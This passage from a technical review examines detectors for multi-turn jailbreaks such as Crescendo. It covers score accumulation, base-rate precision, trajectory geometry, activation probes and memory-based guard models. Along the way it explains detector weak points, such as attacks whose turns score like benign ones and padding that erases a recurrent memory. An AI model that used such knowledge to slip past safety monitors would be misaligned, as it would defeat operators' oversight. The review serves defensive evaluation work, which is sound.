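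All the conversations appear to have been attempted attacks, so their 15.1% isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense. Those 523 alarms were probably for attempts that failed, which an operator might want to know about. The low recall is more informative, although half the runs used a simple keyword scorer and the researchers don't report the two halves separately. They also compare this recall with the 93% success rate that the monitor's original developers reported on another benchmark, which contained more suspicious subtasks. The original design didn't specify how to accumulate the scores, so the two tests may also have accumulated them differently.

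### Weak evidence and no evidence

Pooling can amplify a small difference in scores between attacks and benign use, but it can't create one. If a score is equally common in both, its log-likelihood ratio is 0, and any number of such turns adds up to 0. In the earlier example where X comes before P in benign conversations and before Q in attacks, every prompt by itself has a log-likelihood ratio of 0, so the CUSUM statistic would never change.

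*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested this limit on software agents, using attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent processes. The detector scores each message or tool output separately. The accumulator subtracts the median benign score, about 0.43 to 0.45, from each new score and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. Any single score of 0.50 or more triggers an alarm. Hidden instructions therefore add to the total without triggering an immediate alarm only if they score between roughly 0.45 and 0.50. With a baseline of 0.45, four instructions that each score 0.47 add only 0.08 in total, and instructions that score 0.44 add nothing.

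In the first experiment, Corll inserted instructions to leak code into records of agents at work. The running total rose by 0.051, 0.033, 0.143 and 0.008 in the four attacks that passed the experiment's checks. Each attack was compared with six records that had harmless insertions, and the attack had the larger rise in 17 of the 24 pairs, an ROC-AUC of 0.71. The rise in the highest single score separated attacks from harmless insertions no better than guessing (ROC-AUC 0.42), which suggests that the gain came from accumulating scores. But the four attacks covered only three tasks, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but is little evidence of how often it will.

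The second experiment used other actions, such as downloading files. The detector gave almost every action a score near 0.42, whether harmful or not, and none of the three remaining attacks added anything to the total. At every baseline Corll tried from 0.25 to 0.50, the inserted attacks added no more to the total than the harmless insertions did.

GradSafe may face the same problem on Crescendo, since its scores for single prompts ranked successful attacks no better than chance. A pooling rule that treats higher scores as riskier would have little useful signal to combine.

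Accumulation also adds little when one event already reveals the attack. Corll compared three ways to pool the same scores on nine more concentrated attacks and 40 benign records:

| Pooling rule | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0.86 |
| Maximum | 0.83 |
| Share of events at or above the threshold | 0.66 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The share of events did worst, which is some evidence against the similar persistence term in Peak + Accumulation, although that formula also includes the maximum.

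### When attacks are rare

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and that a pooled detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. The general relation is

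real alarms / false alarms = (attacks / benign conversations) × (TPR / FPR)

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a 2026 paper on predicting violence by defendants awaiting trial, uses this relation to show that if 3% of people go on to commit violence, they must be flagged at least 32 times as often as everyone else for half the warnings to be right. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the ratio has to be 999, so a detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% per conversation.

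Compounding false alarms make that target harder to reach. If errors are independent, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% per prompt flags about 1% of ten-turn benign conversations under the any-turn rule. A detector can look strict on single prompts and still produce the 8% above.

Published precision figures can be misleading for the same reason. Corll reports 81.5% for Peak + Accumulation on a test set in which 5.5% of conversations were attacks. With the same error rates and one attack per 1,000 conversations, precision would be about 7%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one when 2% of cases were attacks. At 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%, or about 249 false alarms for every correct one. The paper's detectors also flagged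 benign cases more often when they resembled attacks, so the kind of benign cases in the test mattered as much as the rarity of attacks.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends that developers report what share of each type of attack a detector catches under a strict limit on false alarms. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) similarly measures recall at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

### Blocking or human review

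If the system in the example blocked every flagged conversation, it would interrupt 11 honest users for every attack it stopped. That might be acceptable if the attackers wanted help with a weapon, but not if they wanted rude jokes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about fraud. More false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm leads to a call back to the customer before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

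The harm from a false alarm also depends on how long the block lasts. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that refuses every later prompt once it has refused one. This stops an attacker from rewording a request until it passes, but a single false alarm ends the conversation for an honest user. They accept this tradeoff because they designed the defence for settings where security comes first.

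A precision of 8% is more tolerable when people review the alarms, since a reviewer would read about 12 conversations to find one attack. At five minutes each, the 1,089 alarms would take about 91 hours to review. A service with a million conversations a day would need more than 900 hours of daily review. Review is also slow compared with an attack that takes three or four turns. *CivicShield* estimates a delay of two to 15 minutes for each case, so the operator must either hold the reply until the reviewer decides or accept that the attack may succeed first.

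A second automatic check can reduce both problems. Suppose a larger model examines only the 1,089 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly confirms 5% of the benign ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 50 false ones, for a precision of 62%. The share of all attacks caught falls from 90% to 81%. This calculation assumes that the larger model can clear most of the benign conversations that the first detector wrongly flagged.

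The operator can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* proposes responding to a high conversation score with warnings, added friction, audit logs and stricter handling of later prompts. With a cumulative sum, a low threshold could trigger stricter handling and a higher one could trigger refusal, so a false alarm at the low threshold would do little harm to an honest user.

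## Does an attack give the path of a conversation a recognisable shape?

Pooling scores fails when every prompt in an attack scores like an ordinary one. A detector can instead measure how the conversation changes from one message to the next. An embedding model turns each message into a point, and joining the points in order gives a path. CurvaLID also measures geometry, but of the words within a single prompt.

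Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used such paths from about 2,100 rated conversations to predict how satisfied people were with an assistant. Given two conversations with different ratings, a model that used only path measurements and message timing picked the better-rated one 68% of the time. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80% of the time. The number of turns was itself a significant predictor, and longer conversations tended to get lower ratings.

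In PsychoPass, Ozmen and Majumdar applied the idea to jailbreaks. They reasoned that an attacker has to steer the conversation towards a forbidden subject, and that the steering should affect the path before any single message looks dangerous.

### Measuring a path

PsychoPass embeds the model's replies as well as the user's prompts, so a three-turn conversation has six points. Ozmen and Majumdar tried two embeddings. In the lexical one, each coordinate stands for a word and is high if that word is frequent in the message and rare elsewhere. The semantic one comes from a neural network, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and its coordinates have no such simple meaning.

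Three of the measurements are easy to compute by hand:

- Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive points.
- Displacement is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last.
- Directness is displacement divided by path length.

Suppose three messages lie at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 0). Each step has length 5, so the path length is 10. The displacement is 6, so the directness is 6/10, or 0.6. If the middle message were at (3, 0), the path would be a straight line of length 6, with a directness of 1.

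PsychoPass finds the longest run of decreases in each of the 100 coordinates that vary most, then records the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of those run lengths. Steps with no change also count towards a run. For example, if a coordinate takes the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 over five messages, it falls twice, rises once and falls again, so its longest run is 2.

Other measurements include the average step, displacement per message, and whether unusual values come early or late. The researchers computed every measurement separately for the whole conversation, the user's prompts alone and the replies alone. They then trained two standard classifiers on the results: logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the measurements, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

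### Why the first result was almost perfect

In the first experiment, the classifiers distinguished successful from failed attacks among the 7,525 Crescendo runs, with an ROC-AUC of 0.991.

Almost all of that came from the length of the conversation. The attacking program stopped when it succeeded or after eight turns, so every failed attack lasted eight turns. Successful attacks lasted 3.3 turns on average. Labelling every conversation shorter than eight turns a success would misclassify only the attacks that succeeded on the eighth turn.

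The researchers' measurements included the number of turns. When they removed it, the ROC-AUC stayed at 0.991 because path length, which grows with every message, served as a substitute. Dividing path length by the average step gives the exact number of steps, so the remaining measurements still contained the count.

Directness is meant to measure how purposefully a conversation moves, but it can also vary with the conversation's length. In a lexical embedding, messages that share few words are all roughly the same distance apart. If that distance is 1, a three-turn conversation has five steps and a directness of 1/5, or 0.2. An eight-turn conversation has 15 steps and a directness of 0.07. The shorter conversation scores three times as high, even if neither had a clear direction.

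None of this would help a live monitor, because after three turns an attack that is about to succeed is the same length as one that will fail five turns later. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that anyone comparing conversations of different lengths report results both before and after making the lengths equal.

### How much of the signal was length?

The researchers estimated that length accounts for 95.1% of the squared discriminability. Discriminability, written d′, is the gap between the average scores of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

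ROC-AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An ROC-AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a d′ of 3.35, and 0.700, the best result they obtained with equal lengths, corresponds to 0.74.

Their calculation also assumes that, among attacks with the same outcome, the length measurements are independent of the shape measurements. The two contributions then add like the sides of a right triangle:

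3.35² = (length d′)² + 0.74²

This gives a length d′ of about 3.27, and 3.27²/3.35² is about 95.1%.

The decimal place suggests more precision than the method allows. The failed attacks all had exactly eight turns, so their lengths don't follow a bell curve. The 0.991 and the 0.700 also come from different sets of conversations. With the weakest of the equal-length results, 0.653, the same formula gives length a share of about 97%. Because the researchers obtained the length term by subtraction, the formula fits the two results automatically and can't be tested against them. Length clearly dominated, but its exact share depends on the assumptions.

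### What remained at equal length

For the second experiment, the researchers kept only attacks that had lasted at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, 21.9% of them successful attacks. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over ten repetitions:

| Embedding | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| Semantic | 0.672 | 0.653 |

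These results are better than guessing but weak. The best version caught 68% of the successful attacks but, judging by its precision of 32%, also flagged about 40% of the failed ones.

The cut made the comparison fairer but removed most of the successful attacks. The six-turn set has only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 in the full collection. The test therefore leaves out the typical Crescendo attack, which succeeds in three or four turns. The attacks that remain took longer to succeed, and their paths may differ from those of faster ones.

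Ozmen and Majumdar describe the remaining signal as a geometric fingerprint that depends little on the embedding. Overall accuracy was similar for both embeddings, but the useful measurements differed. The longest run of decreases and the timing of unusually low values mattered most with the lexical embedding, while path length mattered most with the semantic embedding. No measurement was reliably useful in all four combinations of embedding and classifier, which is hard to reconcile with a single characteristic shape.

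PsychoPass interprets long runs of decreases as the target model gradually conceding. However, it counts unchanged values as part of a run, and most words are absent from most messages, so their lexical coordinates stay at zero. A word that appears once near the start and never returns would therefore produce a long run. Some runs may reflect how often words recur rather than any change in the model's resistance.

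The identity of the target model is a more serious problem. The attack succeeded 48% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, 69% against Llama 3.1 8B, 80% against Mistral Small 3.2 and 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B. The measurements include the replies, which differ in length and variety between models. A classifier could therefore predict the outcome better than chance just by recognising the target's writing style.

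In the full collection, a classifier given only the identity of the model under attack would reach an ROC-AUC of about 0.66, assuming equal numbers of attacks on each model. The figure could be higher or lower for the six-turn set, which has different success rates. But 0.66 is close enough to the reported 0.65 to 0.70 that the shape of the path may add little. Training the classifier on attacks against three of the models and testing it on the fourth would help settle this. The researchers leave open whether the signal reflects the attacker's behaviour or response patterns specific to each model.

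### The first two turns

The third experiment tested whether the signal appears early enough to act on. The researchers took the same 2,926 conversations and removed turns from the end, one at a time. They ran Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, on the same shortened conversations. All the path results in this table use the lexical embedding:

| Turns kept | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Llama Guard 4 |
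|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

After two turns, the path still predicted the outcome slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.61. If the test set was a fifth of the conversations, as in the other experiments, it contained about 130 successful attacks, which gives a rough 95% margin of 0.06 either way. The result is probably real, but it comes only from attacks that lasted at least six turns. The researchers could also have included many of the faster attacks, since this test needs only the first two turns.

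The comparison with Llama Guard is less impressive than it looks. Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, while the path classifiers were trained on the outcomes of thousands of similar attacks. Every conversation in the test was an attempted attack, so a perfect attack detector would flag them all and have an ROC-AUC of 0.5 on this task. Llama Guard's 0.49 on four-turn openings therefore doesn't show that it missed the attacks.

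Ozmen and Majumdar also offer a proof to explain why a few turns are enough. It shows that a classifier using one measurement can keep its error rate at or below exp(−s²/8), where s is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. For the whole shape signal over six turns, s is 0.74, which gives a limit of 93%. Guessing is wrong only half the time, so the proof guarantees nothing useful here. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% would take a gap of about 4.9 standard deviations.

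### Successful attacks, failed attacks and ordinary use

PsychoPass includes no benign conversations. Its classifiers separate successful attacks from failed ones, so none of its results measure how well a conversation's path reveals an attack in ordinary traffic. An operator would want to stop an attack whether or not it was likely to succeed.

The training data contains no ordinary conversations, so the classifier could only classify a chat about planning a wedding as more like a successful attack or a failed one. The chat might move steadily from the budget to the venue to the menu, with each request building on the last reply, as in gradual escalation. The false positive rate on such chats could be low or very high.

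This undercuts the researchers' claim that a monitor could flag attacks in progress with an ROC-AUC of about 0.65 after four turns. That figure measures how well the classifier ranks attacks by outcome. They also propose, more modestly, that the path score adjust a content filter's sensitivity as the conversation goes on, so that errors in the score would do less harm. This proposal would still need testing on benign conversations.

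Such a test would have to control for length, as Sheta and colleagues did by matching WildChat conversations to attacks by number of turns. It should also include benign conversations that develop like attacks. Hu and colleagues generated some for their benchmark, with rising complexity, changes of topic and many turns but no harmful purpose. A path detector that flagged those as often as real attacks would be detecting complexity or persistence rather than harm.

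Ozmen and Majumdar list further limits. They used only Crescendo, so they don't know whether other attacks leave the same traces. One language model judged success against a fixed threshold, and a different judge might have sorted the conversations differently. They also capped conversations at eight turns, and another cap would have changed both the success rate and how strongly length predicted the outcome.

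The recorded paths are also smoother than those of real attacks because the researchers left out the exchanges that Crescendo discarded after a refusal, up to two per attack. An operator's logs would normally include these exchanges, and a refusal followed by a reworded request may be more informative than the smooth path that remains.

### Movement inside the model

The operator of an open model can also track its internal activations, which may contain information that a separate embedding model misses. *TrajGuard* (2026) does this token by token within a single reply. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks internal states over several turns to decide when an agent should reason at length. It suggests detecting multi-turn attacks only as future work.

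*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines why circuit breakers, a defence that worked on single prompts, failed against Crescendo. Circuit breakers retrain a model so that its internal activations for harmful text move far from their usual position, which disrupts the output. The defence had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time against the retrained Llama 3 8B, compared with 64% against the original.

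The researchers trained probes to tell harmful replies from benign ones, using the activations for each token in thousands of single-turn exchanges. The probes classified more than 99% of held-out tokens correctly. The researchers then applied the probes to the final, harmful reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations. They kept that reply the same and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it.

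The probes classified fewer tokens of the reply as harmful as the model received more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came when the researchers added the first earlier turn. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the harmful content, the share classified as harmful rose sharply. As a Crescendo attack progressed, a probe trained on single exchanges could therefore become less likely to flag the same harmful text.

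In one variation, presenting the whole history as one long user message made almost no difference, so the effect didn't depend on the model treating the earlier replies as its own. In another, preventing the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies increased the share classified as harmful in some conversations but changed little in others, where the user's prompts probably had more influence.

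Five conversations are too few to show how common the effect is. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that the probes may respond to something other than harmfulness that differs between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations. None of their comparisons placed an unrelated, innocent conversation before the same harmful reply. If that also lowered the share, the cause would be having any history at all, not the attacker's gradual steering. The study explains a possible weakness in single-turn defences but does not offer a detector.

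Husieva and Alvarez (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They ran three attack programs, including Crescendo, against three open models. They also used the programs to generate benign conversations with harmless goals, so their study, unlike PsychoPass, compared attacks with benign use. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for benign conversations from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. They then scored each new conversation by its position along that direction at the end of the user's latest prompt.

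Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as they progressed. Separation was best when the model had the full history and generally worse when it had only the latest prompt. The researchers conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by hiding harmfulness from the model.

Both findings can be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied probes trained on single exchanges to the model's replies, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best results from directions derived from multi-turn conversations and measured at the user's prompts. The evidence of harm may remain in the activations but move somewhere a single-turn probe doesn't measure. The studies do disagree about the effect of joining the conversation into a single message, which made almost no difference in the first study and generally weakened the separation in the second.

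The benign conversations in the second study were probably easy to distinguish from the attacks. Their goals included explaining why Napoleon invaded Russia, and the researchers chose test attacks with the highest harmfulness scores. The subject alone could separate the two groups by the late turns, and the researchers acknowledge that later prompts may state the harmful aim more openly. A harder test would compare attacks with innocent conversations on the same sensitive subjects.

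A direction from one attack program also worked less well on the others, especially when X-Teaming, which plans a strategy before it starts, was involved. The directions for different programs were only weakly aligned. A defender might therefore need examples of each kind of attack, and would have no direction for a new one. Husieva and Alvarez say they did not set out to build a defence, and they report no false positive rate on real traffic.

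The meaning of a direction can even reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After the model processed a role-play in which an assistant comes to describe itself as a god, false answers to questions about the role-play's subject scored as more factual than true ones, while the scores of answers to basic science questions changed little. The study covered factuality and ethics, not jailbreaks, but a harmfulness probe could have the same problem. Testing the probe on general questions wouldn't reveal it, because the reversal affected only answers about the conversation's subject.

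### Does history trap the model?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied how earlier replies constrain later ones. They gave three open models series of related questions and recorded whether each reply was a refusal, a factual error or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they added the probability that the model repeats it after showing it to the probability that the model continues without it after not showing it. The sum is 1 if earlier replies have no influence. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of its earlier replies has a 0.7 probability of refusing again after a refusal and a 0.3 probability of continuing not to refuse after a reply that wasn't a refusal.

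Refusal had the highest sums, 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions. After refusing once, the models refused the next question about 90% of the time. For each behaviour, the researchers also measured the angle between the average internal state when the behaviour was present and when it was absent. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Larger angles went with larger sums across all models and question sets (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers describe this as a geometric trap that keeps the model in its current behaviour.

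Much of the persistence may come from the questions instead. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one even with no memory of the first. Shuffling the questions nearly eliminated the link between the angle and persistence, which fits either explanation.

They also ran a better test on Llama, comparing replies to the same question after different histories. The sums for refusal were only 1.17 and 1.05. These figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, because the test used one model and only questions it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The results still suggest that history has a real but much smaller effect.

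Even a small effect could help explain why Crescendo discards refused exchanges, since a refusal left in the history might make the next one more likely. But Simhi and colleagues used simulated series of questions, not attacks, and measured what the model tends to do next rather than what the user intends. An honest user whose question the model refuses by mistake could set off the same persistence as an attacker, so the measure can't serve as a jailbreak detector by itself.

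## How do detectors that remember earlier turns work?

A detector trained on whole conversations doesn't need a fixed rule for combining scores from separate turns, because it can learn from examples which earlier turns matter and how they relate. Its designers can have it reread the whole transcript after each user message, or process each turn once while keeping a compact memory of earlier ones.

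### The cost of rereading

Suppose that every turn adds 300 tokens. A detector that rereads everything processes 300 tokens at the first turn, 600 at the second and 900 at the third. Over n turns the total is 300 × n(n + 1)/2, so it grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length:

| Turns | Tokens processed when rereading | Tokens processed with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
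| 20 | 63,000 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 382,500 | 15,000 |

A detector can avoid some of this work by storing its intermediate results from the previous turn, but the stored results grow with the conversation. With a fixed-size memory, each new turn takes the same amount of computation however long the conversation gets.

Training requires similar extra computation. Kim (2026) points out in *Defensive M2S* that a guard model meant to catch attacks at any stage has to learn from each conversation cut off after one turn, after two, and so on. Kim instead keeps only the user's prompts and puts them in a single list. For 779 conversations, this reduced the training text from 15.7 million tokens to 169,000.

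Shortening the conversations to lists of prompts had inconsistent effects on detection. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, caught 54.9% of attacks with full conversations, 93.8% with the prompts in a bulleted list, and 33.6% with the prompts in a numbered list. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 75.1% to less than 25% with either list. A detector whose results depend so heavily on list formatting probably hasn't learned much about how the prompts relate to each other. Kim's main comparison also gives no false positive rates.

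Rereading has the advantage that no words are lost, but more text doesn't always help. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, gave four language models either the full conversation or only the last five turns:

| Model | F1, full conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
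| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the four detectors did better with the full conversation. The researchers attribute this to dilution, which *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* gives as the reason GradSafe does worse on longer inputs. But in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, rereading the user's earlier prompts cut JDPI's false alarms by more than half.

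### How DeepContext updates its memory

Albrethsen and colleagues work at Highflame, which describes DeepContext as the foundation of its broader security pipeline. The detector first uses BERT, a small language model by current standards, to convert each token of the latest prompt into a vector. It then averages these vectors into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to tokens that its training has linked to attacks.

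The memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that holds a list of numbers and revises it at every turn. DeepContext's GRU has three layers with 2,048 numbers each. For each number, the network computes a proposed value and a gate between 0 and 1, then combines them:

new memory = (1 − gate) × old memory + gate × proposed value

When a GRU updates its memory, a gate near 0 keeps the old value and a gate near 1 replaces it with a proposed new value. A second gate controls how much of the old memory the network uses to compute that proposed value. Both gates depend on the new prompt and the existing memory. A GRU can therefore learn to keep some information for a long time and drop the rest, while the decayed sum discounts everything at one fixed rate.

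Suppose that a parent uses a chatbot to plan a birthday party, and that one number in the memory records whether a guest has a nut allergy. (In a real network, single numbers seldom have such a clear meaning.) The first prompt proposes a value of 1 with a gate of 0.9, which sets the memory to 0.9. The later prompts don't mention allergies, so they propose 0. The table shows what remains if their gates are 0.1 or 0.5:

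| Prompt | Memory with later gates of 0.1 | Memory with later gates of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "One of the guests is allergic to nuts." | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "What games do ten-year-olds like?" | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| "How early should I book a hall?" | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| "Suggest a cake." | 0.66 | 0.11 |

When the parent asks about cake, the detector still has a strong record of the allergy if its gates are 0.1, but three unrelated prompts have nearly erased that record if they are 0.5. An attacker could try to exploit this by padding the conversation with unrelated prompts, although training can keep the gates nearly closed for them.

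Information can also be lost before it reaches the memory. If the first embedding records a food allergy but not which food, no later gate can recover the word "nuts", because DeepContext doesn't reread the text.

A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on what its memory records. *MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents that operate phones, includes 35 pairs of identical actions, and in each pair the user had authorised only one. The guardrail judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with its full memory, but in only seven without the part that records the task. Replacing that part with a free-form summary also made the guardrail less accurate.

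DeepContext's last component is a classifier that receives both the memory and the current prompt's embedding. In the party example, it would get the request for a cake together with whatever the memory still holds about the allergy. A single blatant request after a long, harmless chat might change the memory too little to raise an alarm, but the classifier would still receive that request's embedding intact.

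The researchers trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious. They used focal loss, which makes the network concentrate on examples it finds difficult. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − p)² × log(p)

At p = 0.9 the first factor is 0.01, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.25, so an uncertain example counts far more than one the network already classifies confidently. Training made only one pass through the data, to discourage the network from memorising the wording of known attacks.

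### What DeepContext caught

The main test had 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations. DeepContext's F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the nine other detectors. The false positive rates below follow from the reported recall and precision:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Average turns to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 4.24 |
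| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 55% | 3.4% | 5.73 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 36% | 1.8% | 3.12 |

DeepContext, Granite Guardian and GPT-5 Nano raised false alarms at nearly the same rate, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain DeepContext's much higher recall.

The delays are harder to interpret. An average of 4.24 turns would be too late for a typical successful Crescendo attack, but the attacks in this test were longer, with a median of seven turns. Each detector's average also depends on which attacks it catches. Albrethsen and colleagues think Qwen3Guard seems fast because it mainly catches obvious attacks.

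It isn't clear what the paper counts as a turn. Its equations encode only the user's prompts, but its sample transcripts also show a risk score after every reply. If 4.24 counts both prompts and replies, the typical alarm came at the second or third prompt. A more useful figure would be the share of alarms raised before the first harmful reply, the point that a detector called TurnGate tries to locate.

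DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 125 for Granite Guardian. Much of that advantage probably comes from its far smaller model. Without a graphics card, DeepContext took 474 milliseconds.

A memory might make a detector worse at catching ordinary jailbreaks, so the researchers also tested DeepContext on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts. It caught every harmful prompt, and 95% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.98. The next best detector, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.88. The memory therefore did no visible harm when there were no earlier turns to remember. The test doesn't cover a harmful request that arrives after 30 harmless turns, when the memory is full of other material. Amazon's and Microsoft's products for detecting prompt attacks caught 4% and 0% of the harmful prompts, respectively, which suggests that many of them state a harmful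 request without disguising it.

The strong single-prompt result also makes the multi-turn result harder to explain, because an encoder this good might catch many of the 210 attacks under the any-turn rule without any memory. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report a version with the memory switched off, so its contribution to the 0.84 is unknown.

*SpecGuard* includes a comparison of this kind for a memory made of explicit rules. The detector checks each turn for 15 facts, such as whether the user has set out a harmful objective or the assistant has given procedural detail. Ten rules define forbidden combinations of these facts, and six of the rules link two adjacent turns. The table shows what those six added to the other four:

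| Test set | Attacks | Extra attacks caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 1,981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 2,005 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 1,680 | 184 | 5 |

Linking adjacent turns caught an additional 1% to 11% of attacks with little downside. The comparison may understate the value of memory, because some of the 15 facts already summarise earlier turns.

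### A detector that can return to the details

Hu and colleagues, at the security company Zscaler, designed a detector that falls between rereading earlier turns and keeping a fixed memory. An encoder converts each message separately into one vector for the whole message and others for its tokens. A second network, the conversation module, uses these vectors to classify the conversation as a jailbreak or not.

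The module uses attention, a weighted average whose weights the network calculates from the content. If three messages get weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the third contributes most to the result. Self-attention combines the message vectors, so the module can learn how messages relate. Cross-attention uses the individual tokens, so a detail that a message vector doesn't fully capture can still affect the decision. In the party example, the module could find the word "nuts" in the first message when the parent asks about cake.

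This only works while the first message is still in the detector's input. The input includes the 24 most recent messages, or about 12 turns, and at most 256 tokens of each, so a telling sentence near the end of a long pasted document would be cut off. The input also excludes the final reply, so the detector can decide before the user receives an answer.

The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. They first trained the conversation module alone and then trained both parts together, so that the encoder could adapt to the module. The test set had 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. The table compares the full detector with Claude Opus 4.7, which judged the same conversations without special training, and with reduced versions of the detector:

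| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of message vectors | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Self-attention accounts for most of the recall. Returning to the tokens mainly prevents false alarms, perhaps because the details show when an apparent escalation is harmless.

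The full detector's F1 was 0.9394, compared with a reported 0.8691 for Claude, and it raised half as many false alarms. This 0.07 gap probably understates its lead. Claude's recall and precision give an F1 of 0.84 on jailbreaks, while 0.8691 matches the average of its F1 scores on jailbreaks and benign conversations. The detector's average is 0.9487, so it leads by about 0.10 on jailbreaks, or 0.08 on the average.

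Much of this lead may come from the training data. The plain average ignores the order of the messages, yet it did about as well as Claude. The version with one layer of attention caught 90.3% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the four-layer version in the table. The researchers compared versions with different numbers of layers on the test set, so the headline result may be slightly too high.

Hu and colleagues also examined which messages the module attends to. Cross-attention to the 21st message was about 16 times as strong in jailbreaks as in safe conversations, and they take this as evidence that the module has learned to detect escalation. Conversation length could explain part of the difference, because short conversations have no 21st message and they did not match the two groups by length.

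### General models as judges

An operator can also give a transcript to a general language model and ask whether it contains a jailbreak. This needs no training data, and the results improve with better models. In Hu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 59.1% of jailbreaks, Sonnet 4.5 66.1% and Opus 4.7 78.3%. A later model might therefore narrow the gap with the trained detector.

How the operator uses the judge also matters. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% when it received only the last four turns. It caught 47.1% when it checked the full conversation for intent, possible harm and known tactics, with any one positive answer triggering a flag. GPT-5 Nano's 55% in the DeepContext test may understate what it can do, because its instructions demanded a one-word verdict and listed warning signs such as role-play, coded text and direct requests for illegal acts, but didn't mention gradual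 escalation.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports a perfect ROC-AUC for GPT-4o-mini as a judge of synthetic conversations but rules it out for deployment, partly because of cost. At the quoted $0.0003 per conversation, judging a million eight-turn conversations once each would cost $300, and judging them after every turn would cost about $1,350. Many operators could afford that. The delay of one to three seconds and the need to send private conversations to another company are more serious objections.

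### Attacks missing from the training data

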